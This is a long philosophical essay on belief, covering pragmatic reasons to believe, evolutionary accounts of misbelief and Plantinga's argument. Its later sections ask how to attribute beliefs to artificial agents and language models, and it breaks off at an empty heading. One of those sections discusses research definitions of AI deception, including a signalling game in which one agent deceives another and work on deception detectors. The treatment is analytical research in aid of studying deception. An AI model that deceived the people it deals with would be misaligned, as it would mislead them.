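Suppose instead that someone offers a man of average height $1 million to believe that he is seven feet tall. Believing it will not make him any taller, so his evidence will count against the belief both before and after he acquires it. To keep the belief, he will probably have to forget how he got it. The climber, by contrast, can remember why he became confident and can cite his confidence as a reason to expect success. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) discusses self-fulfilling beliefs like the climber's as a challenge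 to Williams.

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for believing something. They can admit that the climber and the man with the bribe have excellent reasons to act, but they say these are reasons to *bring a belief about*. The climber might recall every gap he has cleared, and the other man might visit a hypnotist. Williams discusses a father whose son has almost certainly drowned. If the father wants his son to be alive, hypnosis would not help, because it will not bring his son back. If he wants relief from his misery, hypnosis could provide it. Neither desire gives him a reason to think that his son is alive.

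Those who think that practical benefits can be reasons for belief can reply that people often have reasons to be in a state that they can reach only by taking steps. Whiting mentions that someone can have reasons for being in London this weekend. If she has to catch a train to get there, we would not say that she has reasons only for catching the train. Similarly, a man may need a hypnotist to believe that he is seven feet tall, but that does not show that the $1 million is a reason only for visiting the hypnotist.

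The evidentialist can reply that a reason for belief must be something on which a person could base the belief. The woman can go to London because her sister is getting married there, but the man cannot conclude that he is seven feet tall because he will be paid to believe it. This is a real difference between action and belief, but it concerns how people reason, and it does not show that the money is irrelevant to which beliefs they would do well to have. The two sides can agree that the climber would do well to be confident and that his wish to live is not evidence that he will succeed. Much of the remaining dispute is about which of these facts the phrase "reason to believe" should refer to.

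A person can often get the benefit of a belief without holding it. Whiting imagines a parent who has overwhelming evidence that his son is lying, but thinks that believing the boy would improve their relationship and make him more truthful. The parent might achieve much of this by *treating* his son as truthful, which he can decide to do. The climber in James's example has no such option, because only believing that he can make the leap will get him across.

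## Whether natural selection favours true beliefs

Papineau's account of the purpose of belief assumes that creatures with true beliefs left more descendants than creatures with false ones. Leicester thinks acting promptly was what mattered, so he says the purpose of belief is to guide action.

### A feeling that ends inquiry

Leicester revives Hume's view that belief is a feeling. He thinks that when someone considers whether Nelson ever married, a faint feeling of belief or disbelief attaches to the idea, and that the feeling of belief is the same whatever the idea is about. He cites a brain-scanning study by Harris, Sheth and Cohen, in which people pressed a button to show whether they believed each statement in a series. Believing a statement produced the same pattern of brain activity whether it concerned geography, mathematics or religion. This result fits Leicester's theory, but it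 also fits the view that belief is a single kind of judgement.

In *Nature and Purpose of Belief*, Leicester places belief among the fast, automatic processes that people share with other vertebrates. An animal in danger often cannot wait for more evidence, and a feeling of belief prompts it to act on what it has. In people, belief also ends inquiry, as Peirce said. Leicester argues that this gives "speed and economy" to decisions, and that good, prompt action is important for evolutionary fitness.

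Leicester then points out that belief is a poor sign of truth. In a general knowledge test, a quarter of the answers that students felt certain of were wrong. When Deanna Kuhn asked people why some children do badly at school or why prisoners reoffend, over half the time they could give no genuine evidence for their opinions. In another study, ninety general practitioners held simulated consultations, some with patients whose symptoms might have been due to cancer. The final opinion was "possible cancer" in 67 of the 108 consultations where the doctor's first impression was cancer, but in only 27 of the 104 where it was something else. Leicester thinks we should expect such results if belief stops people from looking further.

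These results are also a problem for his own view. A doctor who overlooks a cancer has a false belief and acts badly because of it. If frequent error showed that the function of belief is not to indicate truth, frequent bad decisions would show that its function is not to guide action either.

The argument from speed has a similar weakness. An animal that formed its beliefs instantly but at random would do no better than one that acted at random. Speed is useful only if quick beliefs are right often enough, so selection may have favoured true beliefs that could be formed quickly enough.

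### Traits that usually fail

*The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) uses an example from Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains functions by their evolutionary history, to distinguish what a trait is for from what it usually does. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though hardly any do. They have this function because the few that succeeded explain why sperm still exist. Similarly, beliefs could have the function of being true even if most of them were false.

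McKay and Dennett also use Millikan's approach to distinguish two kinds of error. A short-sighted man sees a blurred tree because his eyes are not working properly. A woman with perfect eyesight sees a straight stick as bent when it is half under water, although her eyes are working as they did for her ancestors. Counting how many people make each error would not reveal this difference, since in some populations most people are short-sighted.

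Millikan's point answers Leicester's evidence about error, but it does not establish that truth is the function of belief. For that, we need to know whether true beliefs were the ones that helped our ancestors survive. Sullivan-Bissett (2014) argues in *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function* that selection favoured our belief-forming mechanisms because they produced true beliefs. She thinks this explains why someone who asks what to believe immediately considers what is true. But she thinks these mechanisms also have the function of producing beliefs that help the believer function well, whether or not those beliefs are true. On her account, a state is a belief because of its role in motivating action, and its link to truth results from our history, so a creature with a different history might have beliefs without that link.

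Bird (2019), in *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, holds that truth is too low a standard for belief. He says a belief is correct if a properly functioning cognitive system produced it, and that such a belief is knowledge. His example is the physicist René Blondlot, who deceived himself into thinking he had discovered a new kind of ray. If such rays had happened to exist, Blondlot's belief would have been true, but we would not call his work successful science.

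A straight stick looks bent when it is partly in water. This is a problem for Bird, because properly functioning eyes can mislead someone who has never seen refraction before. He could reply that eyes did not evolve for looking into water from above. But some systems may make mistakes even in the conditions they evolved for, because those mistakes do little harm.

### Rustles in the grass

Suppose an animal hears a hundred rustles in the grass, two caused by predators and the rest by wind. It saves 99 units of fitness each time it flees from a predator and loses 1 each time it flees from the wind.

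| | Correct responses | Gain from escapes | Cost of needless flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flees | 2 | 198 | 98 | 100 |
| Never flees | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An animal that flees at every rustle does much better than one that treats every rustle as the wind, so selection will favour it, even though it is wrong 98 times out of a hundred and the other is nearly always right.

The psychologists Haselton and Nettle (2006) develop error management theory in *The Paranoid Optimist*. A false alarm and a missed danger are both errors, but they are rarely equally harmful. If one kind of error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary time, the theory predicts that minds will tend to make the other kind, even if they make more errors overall. Engineers follow the same principle when they make smoke detectors sensitive enough to give some false alarms, because missing a fire is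 worse.

Haselton and Nettle work out how much evidence an animal should require. Let *e* be what it hears, *B* the benefit of fleeing from a predator and *C* the cost of fleeing from nothing. It should flee when:

> P(*e* given a predator)/P(*e* given no predator) > (P(no predator) × *C*)/(P(predator) × *B*)

The left side measures how strongly the sound points to a predator. It is 1 if the sound is equally typical of predators and wind. In the example, the right side is (0.98 × 1)/(0.02 × 99), or about 0.49. The animal should therefore flee even from some sounds that are more typical of wind than of predators.

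Their example is a snake that looks like a stick. They assume that there are nine sticks for every snake, and that missing a snake is up to fifty times as harmful as retreating needlessly. If it is fifty times as harmful, the animal should retreat whenever the ratio is above 0.18, which means the chance of a snake is more than about 2%.

The theory can also predict reluctance to believe. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. They assume that 40% of men will desert, and they assign a loss of 5 to missing a committed partner and a loss of 30 to desertion. The woman should then believe in his commitment only if the evidence is more than four times as likely to come from a committed man as from a deserter.

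Haselton and Nettle call a threshold of 1 unbiased, but it does not always produce the most true beliefs. If there are nine sticks for every snake, an animal will be right most often if it concludes that it is looking at a snake only when the ratio is above 9. A threshold other than 1 may therefore reflect only how rare snakes are. To find out whether the consequences of errors have moved an animal's threshold away from the most accurate one, we have to compare it with 9.

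### Biased belief or cautious action

The animal that always flees may not have any false beliefs. Selection could have made it cautious by giving it a low threshold for action. For example, it might have a credence of 0.02 that each rustle comes from a predator, which is exactly right, and flee because its threshold is only 0.01.

McKay and Dennett raise this objection with the example of crossing a road. People look both ways even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. They believe only that a car might be coming, not that one is. If they had to bet their lives on whether there was a car, they would bet that there was not, because both mistakes would then be equally bad.

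Haselton and Nettle's definitions do not allow for this distinction. They define "adopting a belief" as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, the forager who left the mushroom alone had adopted the belief that it was poisonous, even though she would have bet that it was edible.

We can tell the two explanations apart by changing how much an animal loses from a needless flight. Suppose food becomes so scarce that it loses 10 each time. Fleeing from a hundred rustles would still save 198 but would now lose 980. An animal with an accurate credence of 0.02 would do better to stay, because the action threshold has risen to 10/109, or about 0.09. An animal that thought half of all rustles were predators would keep running and might starve.

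An animal that judges danger accurately does as well as one that overestimates it when fleeing loses them little, and better when fleeing loses them a lot. This is a good reason to expect selection to favour cautious action rather than exaggerated belief, at least in creatures whose circumstances vary. But the accurate animal must keep track of the danger separately from what it would lose by fleeing. A simpler creature may just have a rule that makes it run from rustles, and then it is doubtful whether it has a credence about predators.

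Some human biases seem to affect how things appear to people, not only how people act. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by John Neuhoff in which listeners heard loudspeakers moving on cables. The listeners judged sounds getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds getting quieter. Being ready too early for an approaching object is usually better than being ready too late, but the listeners' estimates themselves were wrong.

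Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people may inherit biases like this one in perception, and others in fear and disgust. But he argues that they learn their biased beliefs about things they cannot perceive, such as whether a man is honest. For example, women tend to doubt men's commitment, but not if they are past the menopause or strongly interested in a committed relationship. Fox thinks the women who do have this bias have learned how much an unsupported pregnancy would harm them. This is plausible, but an inherited tendency could also change with a woman's age and aims, so the pattern does not show whether the bias is learned or inherited.

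Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, studied this distinction with a model and an experiment. Both indicated that people make minor errors more often to make serious ones less often. In the model, a cognitive bias could also distort beliefs as they spread through a population by social learning, but beliefs often still evolved in the correct direction unless the bias was strong.

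*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* presents a different model, in which selection favours greater accuracy when errors do serious harm. The best degree of bias depends on the difference between the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed detections, whereas the best investment in telling when a response is needed depends on their sum. An animal that loses a great deal by either mistake should therefore evolve better hearing, and not just a greater readiness to take alarm.

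### Beliefs that help because people hold them

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection might have favoured directly. These beliefs had to have systematically helped our ancestors, and to have been useful themselves rather than a side effect of something useful. This ruled out lucky accidents, such as when a man gets the time of his flight wrong and misses a plane that crashes.

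This excludes false alarms. A smoke detector that sometimes goes off when there is no fire is better than one that misses fires, but nobody would want the false alarms if a detector could catch every fire without them.

McKay and Dennett also reject several better-known candidates, including Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. One objection is that a man who believes his own lie about where the food is cannot find it himself. They also mention preliminary findings that people who scored high on self-deception were, if anything, less likely to be chosen as partners when the stakes of a game doubled.

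Another proposal is that belief in watchful gods evolved because it kept people from cheating. In one experiment, researchers casually told students that a ghost had recently appeared in the testing room, and these students were less willing to cheat on a computer task. But the researchers did not record who believed in ghosts. McKay and Dennett suggest that the effect may have come from an alief, like the one that makes a man tremble on a glass bridge he knows to be safe.

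McKay and Dennett accept one candidate, positive illusion, an unrealistically favourable view of oneself, one's prospects or the people one loves. In one study they cite, 95% of people rated their partners above the average partner for qualities such as intelligence and warmth. McKay and Dennett think such beliefs may help couples stay together while raising children. They also discuss a study from the late 1980s of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. The men who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than the others, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and time since diagnosis.

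In these cases the belief itself seems to produce the benefit. A patient whose hope keeps his stress down loses that benefit if he gives up hope. He resembles James's climber, except that the climber's confidence makes itself true, while the patient may live longer than he otherwise would and still be wrong about his chances. McKay and Dennett add that the falsity of such beliefs is not what makes them useful. A father who overestimates how clever his daughter is may look after her better, but he would look after her just as well if she really were as clever as he thinks.

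The evidence that selection favoured these illusions is weak. McKay and Dennett warn that happiness is not the same as genetic fitness, and the AIDS study measured how long men lived, not how many descendants they had. Some of the men may have accepted death because they could feel themselves getting worse in ways the researchers did not measure. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret, because people choose partners who have the kind of warmth or humour they like.

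In *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, Millikan (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions meet McKay and Dennett's criteria. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also thought the case for positive illusions was weak, but believed that useful false beliefs were common. McKay and Dennett (2009) replied in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, where they tried to find a middle position between critics who saw no convincing evidence for such beliefs and those who thought them obvious and widespread.

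*Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* reports that Johnson and Fowler, using a game-theoretic model, found that overconfidence could be evolutionarily stable in many environments, especially uncertain ones, as long as its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

However, useful false beliefs tend to stop working when the people who hold them can check them. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night to get its owner out of bed. Once she discovers this, she subtracts ten minutes and goes back to sleep. People who wear lenses that distort or invert what they see make serious mistakes at first but adjust within days. A positive illusion is more likely to last if it concerns something vague, such as how good a friend one is, than if it concerns how far one can jump.

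### Seeing what pays

The psychologist Donald Hoffman defends a more radical claim, often summarised as "fitness beats truth". He thinks that selection tunes perception to what is useful to an animal, and that useful perception need not be accurate.

A small example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose there are pools with four levels of salt, all equally common. An animal gets 6 units of benefit from drinking at level 2 or 3, and nothing from level 1, which has too little salt, or level 4, which has too much. It comes to two pools at random and must choose one. Now compare three animals:

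- The first sees only whether a pool is less salty (levels 1 and 2) or more salty (3 and 4). Half the pools of each kind are good, so it gets 3 on average.
- The second sees only whether a pool is drinkable (levels 2 and 3) or not (1 and 4). It gets 6 unless both pools are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 4.5.
- The third sees all four levels. It also averages 4.5.

The second animal does better than the first, although it cannot tell the freshest water from the saltiest. It does as well as the third, and would do better if seeing four levels required a larger brain. For this one task, selection would favour an animal that sees only whether the water is good for it.

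But suppose the animals also need to clean their wounds, for which saltier water is better, and the four levels are worth 0, 2, 4 and 6. The second animal now has to guess, because its drinkable and undrinkable pools are equally good for wounds on average. Over one drink and one wash, the averages are:

| | Drinking | Washing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less or more salty | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Drinkable or not | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
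| All four levels | 4.5 | 4.25 | 8.75 |

The third animal now does best, and its finer perception is worth having if the resources it requires reduce the payoff by less than 1.25. The more different things an animal uses the same perception for, the more it loses by seeing only what matters for one of them. People use what they see for a great many purposes, including many that their ancestors never had. Accurate credences are useful for much the same reason.

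The second animal in the example ignores a great deal, but it isn't wrong about anything. The pools it sees as drinkable really are drinkable for an animal like it. So the example supports the claim that selection favours useful information over complete information, but not the claim that selection favours false beliefs.

### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that if selection cares only about behaviour, it gives us no reason to trust our beliefs. His target is naturalism, which is roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. His argument can be put this way:

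1. Selection favours beliefs only for the behaviour they help to produce.
2. Many false beliefs, combined with suitable desires, would produce the same behaviour as true ones.
3. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, the chance that our minds are reliable is low, or at best unknown.
4. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including her belief in naturalism.

Plantinga argues that someone who accepts both evolution and naturalism undermines her own reasons for accepting them. He does not conclude that evolution is false, and he thinks God could have used it to produce reliable minds.

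The second premise is true of any single action. An animal might run to its burrow because it believes there is a predator in the grass and wants to live, or because it believes that rustling means rain and wants to stay dry. Either belief would save its life on this occasion.

The best reply is that animals use a belief with more than one desire, a fact that Whyte's formula also relies on. When the second animal gets thirsty, its belief about rain will lead it to wait beside the rustling grass for a drink. To keep it safe, we would have to give it another false belief, perhaps that rain is poisonous, and then another to explain why it drinks from puddles. The more desires and situations we consider, the harder it is to find false beliefs that would always lead to the right behaviour. If we did find a complete set, we might suspect that we had misinterpreted the animal, and that its supposed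 belief about rain was really about predators.

This reply makes it likely that beliefs with many practical uses are roughly true, but it does not show that they are true in every respect. Schloss and Murray (2010) point out that useful beliefs might vary reliably with reality without representing it truthfully. For instance, villagers might believe that a demon lives wherever there are snakes. They would stay out of the long grass, and nearly everything they did because of the belief would keep them safe. The belief would mislead them only when they tried something new, such as driving the demon out with a song and then walking in barefoot.

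The reply is also weaker for beliefs that have never made any practical difference. Our ancestors did not die younger for being wrong about the origin of the universe or the existence of God, so we cannot argue that selection made people reliable about such things. Scientists can partly answer this worry, because they build theories about distant stars with instruments and calculations that they can test on nearer things, and they notice when a prediction fails. Naturalism and belief in God are both harder to test in this way.

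## What it means for an artificial agent to believe something

Ramsey identified a chicken's belief about caterpillars from what it did, since it could not say what it believed. Some computer scientists identify the beliefs of artificial agents in the same way, often because they want to study deception. Deceiving someone means causing them to have a false belief, so we cannot say whether one program has deceived another until we decide what it takes for a program to believe something.

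Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from an earlier paper by Ward and others, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. An agent believes a proposition if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

The definition mentions only behaviour, so we can apply it without knowing how the agent works inside.

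### The robot and the gate

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a house. A short road leads through a gate, and a long road goes around it. The robot takes the short road when its camera shows the gate open and the long road when its camera shows the gate shut. One day the camera is off, and the robot takes the short road. It would have done the same if it had seen the gate open, and would have taken the long road if it had seen the gate shut, so by the definition it believes that the gate is open. If the gate is shut, the belief is false.

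It does not matter why the robot took the short road. It may have calculated from the time of day that the gate was probably open, or a programmer may have made the short road the default whenever the camera sends no picture.

Another robot takes the long road every day, whether its camera shows the gate open or shut. It would not have acted differently if it had observed the opposite, so it fails the second condition for both "the gate is open" and "the gate is shut". We cannot identify any belief about the gate from its behaviour.

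This seems right for a robot that ignores its camera, but less right for the original robot if we load it with a wardrobe too wide for the gate. It will take the long road whether the gate is open or shut, so by the definition it has no belief about the gate until someone unloads the wardrobe. A human driver would not stop having an opinion about the gate just because her van was too wide for it. We could avoid this result by asking what the robot would do with other parcels, but then its belief would no longer depend only on the choice it is making now.

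The definition works better when the robot can check. Suppose its camera is off and it phones the house to ask whether the gate is open. It would not have phoned if it had seen the gate either open or shut, so by the definition it has no belief either way. That is a reasonable description of an agent that is asking.

### Almost sure that the gate is open

Suppose the short road takes 10 minutes if the gate is open, and the long road always takes 20. If the gate is shut, the robot must wait for someone to fetch it, because the lane up to the gate is too narrow to turn round in, and the delivery takes 150 minutes. The robot's camera is off, and its credence that the gate is open is 0.9. The short road's expected time is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 150 = 24 minutes, so the robot takes the long road.

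The agent would have done the same if it had seen the gate shut, and would have taken the short road if it had seen the gate open. By the definition, it therefore believes that the gate is shut, even though it is 90% sure that the gate is open.

This is because its credence is below the threshold for taking the short road, which is about 0.93. If someone widened the lane so that a delivery after a wrong guess took only 60 minutes, the expected time by the short road would be 15 minutes. The robot would then take the short road and count as believing that the gate is open, even though its information about the gate had not changed.

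*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) instead represents an agent's beliefs as a model of how things in its environment cause one another, with probabilities attached. An agent's answer is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model. If the householder asks about the gate, the robot's honest answer is therefore "open".

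The two accounts can conflict over a single answer. Suppose the robot says "open" to get the householder to wait at the front door, and the gate turns out to be shut. The robot has given its honest best guess, but by the behavioural definition it did not believe that the gate was open, because it took the long road. Sahbane and colleagues count this as deception, because the robot intentionally influenced what the householder does and she now has a false belief that it does not share.

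We could avoid the conflict by deciding which behaviour matters. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) infers language models' beliefs from their answers to questions, but acknowledges that answers give only a narrow view of those beliefs. The robot's answer is a better guide to its opinion of the gate than its route is, because the two possible wrong answers are equally bad. But the definition itself gives no reason to prefer one kind of behaviour over another.

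### Whether the robot merely accepts that the gate is shut

One could reply that the definition describes acceptance and was never meant to capture everything we mean by "belief". The robot treats the gate as shut when choosing a road, much as a builder may budget for higher prices than he expects to pay.

This is a good description of the robot, but it makes the definition less useful for studying deception. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller's best policy is always to defend, and the target's is to attack only if the signaller retreats. When a weak signaller defends, the target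 holds back, just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller has deceived it.

That verdict is plausible, because the target has good reason to think that the signaller is strong. But suppose that 60% of signallers are weak, and that the target would lose ten times as much by attacking a strong signaller as it would gain by attacking a weak one. It should then attack only if it is more than 10/11 sure that the signaller is weak. It still holds back when a weak signaller defends, so by the definition it still falsely believes that the signaller is strong. In fact it correctly thinks that the signaller is probably weak, and it holds back out of caution, not because it has been fooled.

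A better way to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour is to vary the choice, as Ramsey did with his traveller. Suppose we gradually reduce the time the robot loses if the gate is shut. It will switch to the short road when a delivery that way with the gate shut would take less than 110 minutes. At 110 minutes, a credence of 0.9 that the gate is open gives the short road an expected time of (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 110) = 20 minutes, the same as the long road. An observer who knows the other times can therefore work out from the switch that the robot's credence is 0.9.

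### Models that are good enough for a choice

To estimate how long each road will take, the robot needs a world model, which is internal information it can use to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. The term has no settled meaning in current research. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to systems that predict how an environment will change, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict future observations and actions together. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment.

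An agent's goals determine what its model can leave out. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down if people want to cross, regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. But if it also has to minimise its travel time, the number of people matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker.

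A model can also be false without leading to worse decisions. Suppose the lane is still narrow and the gate is open on nine days out of ten. In the robot's model, the gate is always open and the short road always takes 24 minutes. Both are false, since a trip takes 10 minutes when the gate is open and 150 when it is closed. But 24 minutes is the correct average, so the robot chooses between the roads as well as it would with a true model.

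We can call two models value-equivalent, for a given set of choices, if they assign the same expected value to every available action. If developers train a model only to predict average delivery times, the training will not favour a true model over a false one if both predict those averages perfectly.

Suppose a customer orders ice cream, which must arrive within 15 minutes. The true model gives the short road a 0.9 chance of success and the long road none. The false model gives neither road any chance, so a robot that relies on it has no reason to prefer the short one. The two models are therefore no longer equivalent, as they were for the old task. The animals that could tell only whether water was drinkable had the same problem when they needed to clean their wounds.

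Adding tasks therefore rules out some false models. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does well enough across enough situations must contain an approximately true model.

### Doing well when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment whose parts affect one another. They imagine making many different changes to this environment, such as fixing one part in a certain position, and asking what the agent would do after each. They assume that:

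- the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which its success depends, just as the robot's choice of road does not open or shut the gate;
- some changes to the environment would change which decision is best;
- the agent makes the best decision after every change in a very large set, which includes random mixtures of simpler changes.

They prove that, in almost all such environments, an observer can work out from the agent's decisions how everything that affects its success is causally connected, and with what probabilities. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal connections. When the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

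The proof works by finding the mixture of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose we tell the robot that, with probability *q*, we will prop the gate open, and that otherwise we will leave it alone. If the gate is open with probability *p* when nobody interferes, it will now be open with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. The robot should take the short road once this is above 13/14, the exact value of its action threshold. If it switches when *q* is 2/7, then:

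> 2/7 + (5/7)*p* = 13/14, so *p* = 0.9

We have recovered the probability from the robot's choices without examining its internals. Doing the same for every part of the environment takes many more mixtures.

The recovered model is causal because the agent has to cope with interference. Friedl and colleagues describe a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. It learns that the anemometer has jammed and now always reads zero. If its developers check its answers against another station, it should stop relying on the anemometer and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is. To do this reliably, it must treat the wind as the cause of the reading, not the reverse.

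### Doing well at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goals. The agent can now affect its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of an action leading from one state to another does not change over time, and that the agent has at least two possible actions and does not choose between them at random.

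A goal can be a sequence of smaller goals, such as going to the depot, then the gate, then the house. The number of steps in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of success, for every goal up to depth *n*, is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

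The proof again involves finding a switch. Suppose a gate sticks and opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push the gate ten times, shutting it whenever it opens. Before starting, the robot must turn left to commit to the goal of the gate opening at most *r* times, or right to commit to the goal of it opening more than *r* times.

If *r* is 6, the left-hand goal has a 35% chance of success, so the robot should turn right. If *r* is 7, the left-hand goal has a 62% chance, so it should turn left. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can conclude that the gate opens on roughly seven pushes out of ten. A hundred pushes would give a more precise estimate.

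If *P* is the true probability that an action will lead from one state to another, Richens and colleagues show that an observer can estimate it with an error of at most:

> √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For the sticking gate, *P* is 0.7. If the agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance at every goal up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the depth is 10,001, the error is at most about 0.007, and even if the agent has only 10% of the best possible chance at those goals, it is at most about 0.02. The limit is less informative for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is large if the true probability is 0.001. An agent can therefore do well without having learned much about rare events.

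Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment and to agents that sometimes choose at random. If an agent tosses a coin to decide which way to turn instead of learning about the gate, it succeeds only half as often as the best agent when one of the two goals is impossible. The theorem for agents that choose at random requires them to do better than that. Cifuentes also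 shows that the agent needs to be good at fewer goals, because goals with only two alternatives are enough.

### Agents that escape the theorems

An agent that only pursues goals it must achieve in a single step can perform perfectly without containing a recoverable model of its environment. To choose well, it may only need to identify which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent need not reveal any limits on the probabilities in its environment.

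The theorems also don't cover the robot that always takes the long road, because it does badly at any task for which the gate matters. Nor do they cover the robot that thinks the short road always takes 24 minutes, if its only task is to choose the road that is faster on average. Neither theorem shows that these robots have no model. The robots may contain a great deal of information that their behaviour does not reveal.

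### Why carrying a model is not yet believing

Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also say it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. For example, a robot could run on an enormous lookup table that lists what to do next for every goal and every sequence of events so far. If the table is good enough, an observer can work out from it how often a particular gate sticks, even though no part of the robot estimates this and the robot never makes a prediction.

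The recovered model also covers only some of the things an agent might have beliefs about. It gives the chance that the gate will open when the robot pushes it, but not whether the gate is open now, because the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can always see this. The theorem therefore does not cover the belief we first ascribed to the delivery robot, which was about a gate it could not see because its camera was off.

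Another difference is that beliefs can be false, whereas the model recovered using the theorems is close to the truth. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes. Their reports are always correct, but he ignores them and wrongly rules a goal offside. The referee's beliefs about his linesmen explain his mistake, but we can't use the theorems to identify those beliefs, because the theorems apply only to agents that do well.

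Richens and colleagues partly answer this. If we assume instead that an agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. An observer could then discover the referee's suspicions from his decisions. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was supposed to prove.

### An inner state that the agent uses

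On a representationalist view, an agent believes that a gate is open if it has an internal state that represents the gate as open and uses that state to decide what to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a version of this view on which an explicit representation is necessary and sufficient for belief. It favors a more liberal view, on which an explicit representation may be sufficient but is not necessary.

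Engineers can build machines that fit the representational view. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) describes an autonomous car that stores a set of possible situations, each with a past, a present and possible futures. The car is convinced of whatever is true in all of them, and it chooses the action that looks best given this set.

In her example, the car's goal is to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the other car is fast, it will be out of the way in time, but if it is slow, the two will collide. The car's knowledge base lists red cars as fast and blue cars as slow, and its camera mixes up the two colours at a distance. When a slow blue car appears, the turning car concludes that a fast red one is coming. It moves forward one square, which it would have done in any case. From there it sees the colour correctly, changes its belief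 and drives straight on.

The car had a false belief as it moved forward. The behavioural definition does not identify this belief from that move, because the car would have moved forward whatever it had observed. The representational view does identify the belief, and it explains why the car would have crashed if it had needed to decide one square earlier.

A representation counts as a belief only if the agent uses it in the right way. The robot's memory might contain an old map that shows the gate as shut but that its program never reads. The robot also represents the gate as shut when it calculates what would happen if it took the short road and found the gate shut. Neither is a belief that the gate is shut. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that not every state that represents something is a belief, because a belief is defective if it is not true. The robot's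 calculation is not defective if the gate turns out to be open. To count as a belief, the state must be something the robot relies on as its account of how things are, whatever its task. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests a similar condition, that a believer is disposed to reason as well as act in ways that would make sense if the proposition were true.

On this view, the robot that is 90% sure the gate is open is no longer a problem. It stores that probability as the number 0.9, and uses it both to choose a road and to answer the householder. Changing the lane's width changes which road it takes but not the number. We know what the number stands for only because the robot's programmers can tell us, but nobody assigns meanings to the inner states of a neural network that has learned from data.

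The robot that runs on a table is a harder case. If its table is large enough, it will take the same roads and give the same answers as the robot that stores a number, so someone who only wants to predict its behaviour can reasonably say that it has the same beliefs. But the two robots are very different for an engineer who has to repair them. If the householder starts locking the gate on most days, the engineer can correct the robot that stores a number by changing that number, and everything it does about the gate will change to match. To correct the robot that runs on a table, the engineer would have to change every entry for which the gate matters.

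## Testing and judging the beliefs of language models

Unlike the delivery robot, a large language model has no labelled number in its memory for how confident it is. It is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of existing text, then adjust it so that people like its answers. Nobody decides whether or where it should store what it takes to be true.

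Researchers therefore look for evidence of a model's beliefs in several places. Suppose we want to know what temperature a model believes is best for baking cakes, which is usually about 350°F. We can ask it. We can also record its internal activity while it processes the sentence "Cakes bake best at 350°F", and see whether this resembles its activity for other true sentences. Or we can have it write a program for a smart oven and see what temperature the program sets. The results will often agree, but a model could give the right answer when asked and still write a program that sets the oven to 450°F.

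### What would make an internal state a belief

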